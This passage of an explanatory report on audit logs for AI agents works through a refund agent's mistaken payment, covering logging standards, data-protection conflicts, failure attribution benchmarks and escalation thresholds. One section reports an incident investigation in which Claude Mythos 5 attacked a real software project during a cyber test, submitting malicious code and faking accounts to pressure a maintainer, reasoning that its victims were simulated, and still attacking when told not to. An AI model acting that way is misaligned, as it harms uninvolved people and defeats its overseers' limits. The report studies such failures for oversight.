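| AIMS | Not in the minimum fields | Versioned policy, which the operator must supply | Proof of permission only | Not required |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Request as the service received it | Permissions in force at the time | Approvals and refusals | Result of execution |
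| Sharif | Hash only | Optional reference | Optional note of a human override | Result of execution |

None of them requires the shop to record whether a decision turned out to be right. In Sharif's format, "outcome" means whether the action succeeded, failed, timed out, was denied or was referred to a person. The $450 refund would have the outcome "success", because the gateway paid it as instructed. If the shop used this field to measure how often its agent was right, it would count the mistaken refund as a correct decision.

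Sharif's format also stores only a hash of the arguments, so the log would contain neither the amount nor the order number. The draft allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the log. Unless the shop had set up that system and kept the data, it could learn very little about the refund from the log, even though the log would be well protected.

In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 explicitly requires only the first of these properties and does not mention tampering. Their description fits what the standards bodies are drafting better than what EU law will require in 2027.

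The law sets a minimum, and a company may record more. Legislators have a reason not to specify detailed fields, since one list would have to suit both a hiring agent and the safety system of a lift. But a company that designs its audit trail from the legal text alone will probably miss the data it needs to improve its decisions. Recording everything, however, may conflict with data protection law.

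### The conflict with data protection

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, still applies alongside the AI Act. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. An investigator would prefer to have more data, kept for longer. Pustozerova and colleagues, for example, recommend recording an agent's full context and reasoning, but acknowledge that nobody has yet studied the trade-off with data protection in depth.

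The refund record contains data about three people: the customer who asked for the refund (C-118), the owner of the order (C-362) and the reviewer (E-07). Each of them can ask the shop for a copy of their data, which for E-07 includes the nine seconds spent on the refund request. If the shop searches only by the customer who asked for the refund, it will not find this record when C-362 asks for a copy. When C-118 asks, the shop has to remove the details of C-362's order.

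People can also ask a company to erase their data. This right has exceptions, for example when the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The deployer of a high-risk system will be able to cite the duty to keep logs for six months, although that duty does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The shop has no such duty for its refund agent. It may have to keep the payment details for its accounts, but that would hardly justify keeping the customer's message for years.

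A hash chain makes erasure harder, because deleting an entry breaks the chain just as tampering with it would. Sharif would replace the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and original hash. If the shop erased the first entry in the three-entry refund chain, whose hash was 3fa9, the tombstone would store 3fa9 and the second entry would still match it.

But nobody could recalculate 3fa9 without the erased text, so an auditor would have to trust the shop's stated reason for the erasure. A dishonest shop could erase the lookup that revealed its mistake and call the erasure a privacy request. An outside record of erasure requests would make that harder.

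Replacing data with a hash does not necessarily make them anonymous either, because someone can guess the data and check whether the guess gives the same hash. Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse the hash, which is true of the hash function itself but does not prevent guessing. If the shop has issued 10,000 order numbers, a person who knows the format of the call and the amount can hash all 10,000 possible refunds in less than a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

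### Remedies and what they cost

The shop can use codes such as C-118 in the log and keep the customers' names in a separate identity table. The codes remain personal data for the shop as long as the table exists. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes their row in the table. The log still shows that C-118 asked for the refund and C-362 owned the order, so the mistake remains visible. But the shop can no longer find the customer's records by name or contact them about a refund that later turns out to be wrong. Other details in the log may still identify the customer, especially if they signed their message.

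A second method protects the contents as well. The shop encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text. To erase a customer's data, it must delete the key and every backup of it. The text becomes unreadable, but the chain still passes its check. Some data protection authorities may not accept this as erasure, since the encrypted text still exists.

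Deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. If C-362 asked for erasure, the shop would lose the result of the lookup, which is its evidence that the refund was wrong. It could avoid this by storing a separate, unencrypted entry recording that the owner and requester differ. But it would have to compare them before deleting the key, when it may not yet know that the comparison matters. Accidentally losing the keys would do the same damage to the whole log.

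The shop can also keep different fields for different periods. To do this without breaking the chain, it hashes each field separately with its own random value and builds the chain from those hashes. When a field's period ends, the shop deletes the field and its random value but keeps the hash. The periods below are only examples, since the right ones depend on how long customers can bring claims and how soon mistakes are found.

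| Data | Example period | What the shop can no longer do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message and the text on the reviewer's screen | 6 months | Check whether the agent misread the request or the reviewer missed a clue |
| Reviewer's code and response time | 1 year | Find out whether one reviewer approved several wrong refunds |
| Customer codes and order numbers | 3 years | Match a refund with the gateway's list or find repeated refunds |
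| Amount, versions, rule results and later outcome | 5 years | Compare error rates between versions |

With this arrangement, the shop could still calculate after four years how often refunds under R-12 version 3 had gone wrong. It could not test a new explanation that depended on the wording of customers' messages, because it would have deleted those messages. The shop could keep the full records of a small random sample for longer, if it could justify this under data protection law. The sample would help with common mistakes, but would probably contain few examples of rare ones.

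## How is a failed chain of decisions reconstructed?

On 19 March, customer C-118 complains that no refund has arrived. If the shop has kept its records, it can work back from the complaint to the causes in six steps:

1. Fix the bad outcome by stating what happened and what should have happened.
2. Collect the records.
3. Put them in order.
4. Link each step to the data it relied on.
5. List the candidate causes.
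6. Test each cause by replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded point with one input changed.

### From the complaint to a list of causes

The complaint describes only part of the bad outcome. Working only from "C-118's refund is missing", the shop would look for a lost payment. Once the shop has found the decision record, it can say that the gateway paid $450 on order 5512, which belongs to C-362, when it should have refunded C-118's last order.

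Relevant records can be hard to find. If the shop searches the gateway's list for C-118, it will find nothing, because the payment is on another customer's order. Anthropic describes a similar problem in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering records for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident in it. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The shop should also compare the harness's entries with the gateway's before relying on them, since readers often fail to notice altered records.

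Timestamps usually give the order of events, but the clocks of separate systems can disagree. If the gateway's clock ran three seconds slow, the payment would appear at 14:06:42, one second before the call that caused it. Both records contain the key K-8841, which shows that the payment resulted from that call.

The shop links the steps by tracing each value in the final action back to its source. The gateway refunded order 5512 because the refund call contained that order number. The number came from a lookup that had searched for "Martin", even though the customer was signed in as C-118. The order number was therefore wrong before the agent proposed any refund.

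Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of tracing in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. Their method, CHIEF, uses a language model to turn a log into a causal graph that shows which steps supplied data or instructions to which others. It then works backwards from the failure. If a step received correct data and produced a wrong result, the error began there. If the data were already wrong, the search moves to the step that supplied them. CHIEF also discards errors that the agents later corrected. The shop's identifiers already record many of these links, so no model has to infer them.

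The links suggest several candidate causes, each with its own test.

| Candidate cause | Change in the replay | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched by surname | Search for C-118 instead | The agent refunds C-118's order |
| The new lookup tool handles shared surnames badly | Use the previous version of the tool | The tool returns C-118's order or reports two customers |
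| The agent ignored the owner in the result | Tell the agent to compare owner and requester | The agent stops or asks the customer |
| No policy rule compared them | Add such a rule | The policy decision point denies the call |
| The reviewer's screen left out the owner | Show the owner on the screen | Reviewers reject the refund |

All five tests could succeed, since each change might have prevented the refund on its own. A successful test therefore shows that the change would probably have helped, but not that the shop has found the only cause.

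### Running the replay

A replay must not reach the real payment gateway, or the shop could pay another $450. The harness can return stored results for calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent makes a new call, no stored result exists, so the shop needs a test copy of the tool or a simulator. The replay also needs the original model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

One replay proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the unchanged agent picks the wrong order in 30% of runs. A single correct run after a change would be little evidence that the change worked, since the unchanged agent is right 70% of the time. Ten correct runs in a row would be much better evidence, because the unchanged agent would produce them only 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). The shop therefore also has to replay the unchanged case several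 times to find out how often it fails.

To test the reviewer's new screen, the shop would have to show it to human reviewers who haven't heard about the case, since E-07 now knows the answer. The case should preferably appear among ordinary refunds.

### Which step was decisive?

Researchers who study failed runs usually want to name one decisive step, the step to which they attribute the failure. Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues set the pattern in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Wang and colleagues use, the definition is:

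t* = min { t : Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τₜ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step t* is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The refund has four main steps: the lookup, the refund call, the review and the payment. If the lookup had been correct, the agent would presumably have refunded the right order, so t* is 1.

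Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They choose the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. An earlier mistake is not decisive if a later component has the job of catching it and still could. E-07 could have rejected the refund after the lookup, but nothing else in the shop's process would have stopped the payment after the approval. Under this rule, t* is 3 and the failure belongs to the reviewer.

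*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) picks the earliest step that introduced an error that was relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end. Later steps that only carry the error forward don't count, so the answer is the lookup again. The paper also describes another benchmark, Failure as a Process, that marks three points: the decisive error, the point after which runs no longer recover in practice, and the first visible sign of error. For the refund, these would probably be the lookup, the approval and the name of the wrong owner in the lookup's result.

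The best definition depends on the shop's goal. The shop should start with the lookup if it wants the agent to pick the right order, and with the review if it wants to know why its safeguard failed. Neither definition determines who deserves blame. TraceElephant's rule, for example, selects the review even though E-07's screen showed no reason to reject the refund.

### How much a full record helps

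TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinating agent, and SWE-Agent is a single agent for software work. A program between each system and its language model recorded the requests, responses and tool interactions. Experts then marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

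Chen and colleagues tested several automated ways to find the component and step responsible for a failure. Among the methods that only read the records, the best used an agent that could move around the trace and look up details as needed. When the agent had the correct answer to the original task, it named the responsible component in 65.9% of failures and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%, which is one reason to establish what should have happened before looking for causes.

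They also removed parts of the record. The inputs are what each component received before it acted, such as messages and earlier results. The metadata describe the task, the agents' settings and the system's design.

| What the method could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

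Chen and colleagues report that full records improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in step accuracy, which rose from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. Even with full records, the method missed the step in 70 out of every 100 failures. Component accuracy rose by 22% in relative terms, or 12 percentage points.

The inputs made the biggest difference. In the refund case, they include the lookup's result, which names the order's owner.

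Missing inputs also affect how to interpret results on Who&When, which contains mainly the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from those outputs. With one of the models tested, early methods found the exact step that caused the failure in only about 13% of cases. CHIEF later reached 29.31% for human-designed systems and 52.00% for automatically generated ones, so the early methods had limited the results as well as the incomplete records.

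*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poor score alone can't show whether the record held too little information or the method was too weak. It tested methods with the information available before, during and after a run. The score is the chance that a method rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tau-bench, a set of customer service tasks, the best method averaged 0.645 with partial records and 0.665 with finished ones. Scores were higher on software tasks, at 0.818 and 0.850, but finished records added little in either case.

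Replay helped a little on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system from a suspected step to check what would have happened with a change. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 to 73 correct steps across the three systems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their replays mostly tested one step at a time, so more thorough ones might help more.

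In Magentic-One, the method found only 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may become visible only after later work has failed. They used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

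### Planted errors and natural ones

Some methods perform best on errors that researchers planted, and those results make the problem look almost solved. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program trained to rank the entries in a failed run by how likely each was to be the decisive step. The program compares words and fragments of words, and learns from pairs of entries in the same run. It was tested on three benchmarks.

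| Benchmark | Errors | Failures | Entries per run | Random guess | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 6,257 | 6 | 31% | 90.86% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 218 | 27 | 9% | 27.06% |
| CatchBench (runs from Who&When) | Natural | 126 | 9 | 12% | 37.46% |

Shorter runs explain part of the gap, since a random guess is right more often when there are only six entries. Training data probably explains some of the rest, because Who&When Pro has far more labelled failures to learn from. But the CatchBench runs are only slightly longer than the planted ones, and RecordRoute still found the step in well under half of them.

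Planted errors may also be easier to recognize. Duan and colleagues hid the content words in Who&When Pro and removed the task descriptions, and the program still found 86.75% of the planted steps, so it evidently needed little information about what the agents were doing. The planted steps may differ from the rest in form, such as phrasing, in ways that a real mistake like the shop's lookup would not.

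Zhao and colleagues found a clear case of this in their own data. They planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier step a later one depended on. A simple check for the pattern these edits left found every fault without analyzing the failures themselves. They built a second set without that pattern but could not show that it was sound either, so they don't count results on either set as evidence about real failures.

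Trained methods can also lose accuracy on a new benchmark. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a graph of steps and agents. It identified the faulty step in 63.29% of failures on a benchmark with automatically generated labels, compared with 32.66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on TraceElephant, it identified the faulty step in 18.81% of failures.

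The training data for these programs probably wouldn't include the shop's agent. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found 49.03% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the 49.38% that always choosing the last step would have found.

A program like this could still provide a short list for a person to check. On CatchBench, the decisive step was among RecordRoute's top three choices in 77.78% of failures. That result is less impressive given that simply listing the first three steps would have included the decisive one 51.59% of the time.

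### Long runs

The refund took seconds and had four main steps, but many agents work for much longer. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 recorded steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the decisive one. One agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later steps checked the plan and corrected the budget for food and activities, but left the hotel cost unchanged.

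Zhang and colleagues compared six methods, all using the same fairly small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Five found the exact step in 2.8% to 13.2% of failures. The sixth, their own, found it in 24.1% and came within five steps in 37.4%. It first summarizes parts of the log to find suspicious entries, then goes back to the original text. It also retrieves the instructions that one agent gave another, to check whether they already contained the error.

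It identified the responsible role with 51.1% accuracy, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. The five older methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of failures on Who&When, though this doesn't prove that length is the problem, because the tasks and systems also differ.

People found these runs difficult too. Two annotators who independently examined the same failure chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements before the benchmark was final, and the researchers removed cases that stayed ambiguous. But a method that disagrees with the final label may sometimes have chosen a step that a careful person would too.

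### When several answers are reasonable

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid explanations. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked the steps they thought contributed to the failure. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three.

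Some of these differences reflect reasonable views about how to do the task. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first and saw starting with code as a mistake, but another analyst accepted either approach. In the refund case, one expert might mark the search by surname as the mistake, while another might accept the search and mark the refund call, because the agent should have checked the owner before proposing a payment.

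But not every disagreement reveals a second valid cause, because an expert can overlook a step or be stricter than the others. The experts also had more room to disagree than a precise definition would have left them, because In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guiding perspective. A definition doesn't remove the problem, though, since Zhang and colleagues' annotators had detailed rules and still chose different steps most of the time.

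MP-Bench scores a method by how high it ranks the steps that most experts marked. On runs from a human-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On runs from automatically generated systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31. From these results, In and colleagues conclude that language models are good at this task and that earlier benchmarks made them look weak by accepting only one answer. The results support using models to suggest causes, but they don't show that a model can identify the origin of an error, because a useful ranking can still have the wrong step at the top.

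Their most practical result is that different models complement each other. On the human-designed system, asking three different models once each scored up to 0.50, while asking the best single model three times scored 0.44. The shop could collect suggestions from several models, keep the reason for each, and use replay to decide which ones deserve attention. It would still have to work out how to fix any cause it confirms.

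### How the UK AI Security Institute tested the causes of an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used transcripts and replay to investigate a serious failure in one of its tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a cybersecurity challenge when it attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

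According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team first noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Investigators then examined all 122 runs of the challenge and found unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in ten. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122.

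Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated in its reasoning, so an obvious explanation is that it attacked because it mistakenly believed no real person was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by changing what the model knew. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs a summary regularly replaces the earlier history. The investigators created such a summary of the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

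They then ran Mythos 5 from each edited summary. In one set of runs, it continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its tool calls. In the other, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

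If the mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attack, so the experiment is good evidence against that explanation. Mythos 5's answers also did not match what it did, which shows why asking an agent about a failure can't replace a replay. However, the experiment added the facts to a summary of a plan already well under way. They might have had more effect at the start, before the model had put so much work into the attack.

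The investigators also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant could have the same file. The investigators found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all in favor of the maintainer being simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it continue the task influenced how it read the evidence.

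They could not establish why the model reasoned this way. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training information and experiments needed to test this. They also could not explain why the model's answers and actions differed so much, though its alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long tasks. Much of their evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

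Replay may become less reliable as models get better at recognizing simulations. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. In a separate set of simulated tests, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Similarly, the shop's agent might behave differently in a replay than it would with real money if it realized that the payment gateway was a copy.

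## How do records set the threshold for asking a person?

Policy R-12 sends every refund above $200 to a person. The shop may have picked that threshold because it is a round number. With good records, the shop can instead work out which refunds are worth a reviewer's time.

### Weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an error

Suppose that a review costs c, a wrong refund costs w, and the agent's proposal has a probability p of being right. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes decides, the cost is c. Asking is cheaper when c is less than (1 − p) × w, which gives the rule:

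escalate when p < 1 − c/w

Let c be $4, or about eight minutes of work at $30 an hour, and let w be $80. The threshold is then 1 − 4/80 = 0.95. At p = 0.90, acting alone costs $8 on average, so the $4 review is worthwhile. At p = 0.98, it costs $1.60 on average, which is less than the review.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces this standard result to work on cost and loss from the 1970s. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if p is accurate.

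Real reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the probability r that the decision is still wrong after review. A review then costs c + r × w, and the rule becomes:

escalate when p < 1 − r − c/w

If reviewed refunds are still wrong in 3% of cases, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. For a refund with p = 0.94, acting alone costs $4.80 on average, while a review costs $4 plus $2.40 for the errors that remain.

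This version assumes that the risk after review is the same for every case, which suits a reviewer who works out the answer independently. The shop's reviewers only approve or reject what the agent proposes, so the threshold depends on k, the share of wrong proposals they catch. If they never reject a correct refund, the threshold is 1 − c/(k × w). It is 0.94 for Lee, who caught 90% of the planted errors, and 0.50 for Cole, who caught 10%. The agent would therefore have to be wrong more than half the time before Cole's reviews saved more than they cost. With the shop's current screen, reviewers catch almost no refunds on the wrong order, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

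The cost of an error also varies. If a wrong refund costs its full amount, the threshold for a $200 refund is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. R-12's $200 limit is therefore right if reviewers are perfect and the agent is right 98% of the time regardless of the amount. If the agent is right only 95% of the time, the limit should be $80. The threshold for the $450 refund is 0.99 and the agent's confidence was 0.94, so sending it to a person under R-12 was correct.

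Different kinds of error may need different thresholds too. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) study a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. Their illustrative scenario treats a missed warm day as being as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as three. If the reviewer is never wrong, a prediction of "safe" needs a review when its risk of error exceeds 1%, but "too warm" needs one only above 33%. The shop could similarly set one threshold for paying a refund and another for refusing one.

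Some errors don't belong in this calculation, because a good average can hide a serious fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical fact, such as an amount or an account number. The shop should hold any refund if the requester doesn't own the order, however confident the agent is.

### Calibrating confidence with past outcomes

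The formula requires the actual probability of being right, which may be quite different from the agent's stated confidence. If the agent always overstates its chances by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.85. The agent would skip a $4 review and pay a refund that has an 86% chance of being right, for an expected loss of $11.20.

The shop can correct this by grouping past refunds by stated confidence and comparing each group with its outcomes. Suppose it has checked 2,000 refunds of about the same value:

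| Stated confidence | Refunds checked | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98–1.00 | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| 0.95–0.97 | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| 0.90–0.94 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Below 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 80% |

If reviewers make no mistakes, p has to be at least 0.95 for the agent to act alone. Only the top group reaches that, so the shop should require a stated confidence of 0.98. If 3% of reviewed refunds are still wrong, p has to be at least 0.92, and the second group can stay automatic as well. The third group should go to a person either way, because its refunds were right only 90% of the time. This includes refunds with a stated confidence of 0.94, which would pass a threshold of 0.92 if the score were taken at face value.

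The shop shouldn't read too much into small differences. With 470 correct refunds out of 500, the 95% interval for the second group runs from about 92% to 96%, so its true accuracy could be above or below 0.95. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's behavior that its estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%. But on individual sets of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The shop should therefore make separate tables for refunds that differ in important ways, such as those where several customers share a surname.

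Good calibration alone isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting its average accuracy. If the shop's agent is right 93% of the time and reports 0.93 for every refund, its scores are calibrated but can't help the shop choose which refunds to review.

Agents' unadjusted confidence scores are often far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, asked after finishing its tasks, predicted success in 77% of cases when the actual rate was 22%. But scores can also be too low. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes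 that the scores are useful for ranking cases but can't serve as probabilities until they are recalibrated, as in the table.

A developer can also use recorded outcomes to train an agent to state its confidence more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating, at each step of a task, a confidence that matched whether the attempt eventually succeeded. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Step number and output length explained part of the improvement. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only those two measures did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The trained agent was better at predicting which tasks it would fail than which attempts at the same task would fail.

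More elaborate risk scores may not be worth the extra work. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual each case was. The combined score ranked the river model's errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but using it to choose cases for review took 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for plain confidence. Across 12 other models, it beat plain confidence on only six. The shop can reasonably start with the agent's own score and a table of outcomes.

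### Selective labels and random review

The table's accuracy depends on the sample behind it. If the shop knows the correct answer only for refunds that a person reviewed, it has a problem called selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe this as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. Under R-12, people see the refunds above $200, but nobody checks the smaller ones, and complaints reveal only some of the mistakes.

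De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the usual statistical corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision to review. The shop can't estimate the error rate for small refunds by giving more weight to the small refunds it has reviewed, because it hasn't reviewed any. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a further complication when the people who choose which cases to review know something that isn't in the record. For example, a reviewer might pick a refund because the customer sounded odd on the phone.

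The shop can fix this by also reviewing a random share of the automatic refunds, with a fuller screen than the one E-07 had. Suppose the agent paid 10,000 refunds without review last quarter, and the shop picks 200 at random and finds that 6 are wrong. That 3% error rate implies about 300 wrong refunds in total, with a wide 95% interval of about 110 to 640.

If each error costs $80 and each review costs $4, reviewing these refunds saves money only when more than 5% are wrong, even if the reviewer catches every error. The 3% estimate therefore supports leaving them automatic, but the sample is also consistent with 640 errors, or 6.4%, so it doesn't settle the question. If the shop reviewed 2,000 refunds and found 60 errors, the interval would narrow to about 230 to 385 errors, clearly below 5%. That review would cost $8,000 instead of $800.

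Finding no errors doesn't prove there are none. A quick estimate of the highest plausible error rate is 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so 300 refunds without an error still allow a rate of about 1%, or 100 wrong refunds in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the shop would need 2,995 checks without an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that even this may be too few when cases resemble each other. If one faulty product caused 100 of the refunds, checking those 100 would provide much less information than checking 100 unrelated ones.

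The shop can give refunds different chances of being selected for review, as long as it records the chance for each one. Unequal chances are useful when errors are rare. In an example from Jarmak, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, too few to measure how well a reviewer detects them. Suppose the shop reviews 1 in 10 automatic refunds above $100 and 1 in 100 smaller ones, and finds 5 wrong refunds in the first group and 2 in the second. Each error in the first group represents 10 errors and each in the second represents 100, so the estimated total is 50 + 200 = 250. Without the recorded chances, the shop would see only seven errors and probably conclude that large refunds were the main problem.

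The drawback of this method, as *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) notes, is that small chances produce large weights. Finding one more wrong refund among the small ones would have raised the shop's estimate by 100.

Reviewing only the kinds of refund that went wrong before can miss new problems. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated about 100 reviews from a pool of 4,000 records, where behavior had shifted in places the visible data didn't show. The typical estimation error was 0.066 when reviews concentrated on past errors and 0.058 when they were uniformly random. The difference is modest, and the simulation was built to expose this weakness. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human review as the default when there is money for it, because its validity depends on a selection process that the operator controls. The paper treats a panel of AI judges as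 a supplementary check.

The number of random reviews needed depends partly on how much automation their results will justify. Deng (2026) simulated this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* using public records of online payments. The system could approve payments automatically only if random reviews showed that at most 2% of those approved were fraudulent. All other payments went to a person. Review results arrived after three days.

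| Share reviewed at random | Total share that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

A 5% rate gave too little evidence to automate as much, and at 20% or more the random reviews became the main burden. The best rate was different for the other datasets, so the shop can't just copy the 10%. One of Deng's sample records shows the kind of evidence that can support such a decision: 6,643 random reviews with 85 errors, an average age of 15 days, and an upper estimate of 1.9% for the error rate, just under the limit.

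### Thresholds that models already have

If the shop sets no threshold, the model in effect uses its own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models from four families, using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. For each case, a model received a description and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

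The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Two models from the same company, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had thresholds of 53% and 91%. If the shop needs 95%, GPT-5-mini would pay many refunds that should go to a person. Without the sentence about accuracy, the models' behavior implied that they overestimated themselves in 66% of the conditions tested. A cautious model could also be overconfident, so the shop would have to measure both caution and overconfidence.

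Instructions helped somewhat. In one test, an error was four times as bad as an escalation, so the correct threshold for acting was a 75% chance of being right. The table shows how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
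| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju further trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that took the stated accuracy, calculated the expected cost and chose the lower-cost option. The model then made the right choice in nearly every test, including those on films, which were not in its training data.

But the model had learned to do the calculation, not to judge its own accuracy. Without the sentence stating the accuracy, the model invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, that share was between 48% and 68%. The shop has little reason to train a model for this, since the policy decision point can compare a number with a threshold without any training. Getting the right number is harder, and it comes from recorded outcomes. The eight models are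 smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026, so their exact thresholds matter less than the finding that thresholds vary unpredictably.

### Setting a threshold from expert labels

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, choose a threshold using a method that works even if confidence isn't a probability. They study a workflow in which one model writes an answer and a second scores it and suggests improvements, for up to ten rounds. Each rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If an answer reaches the minimum score within those rounds, the system releases it. Otherwise, a person does the task.

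Their method has four steps:

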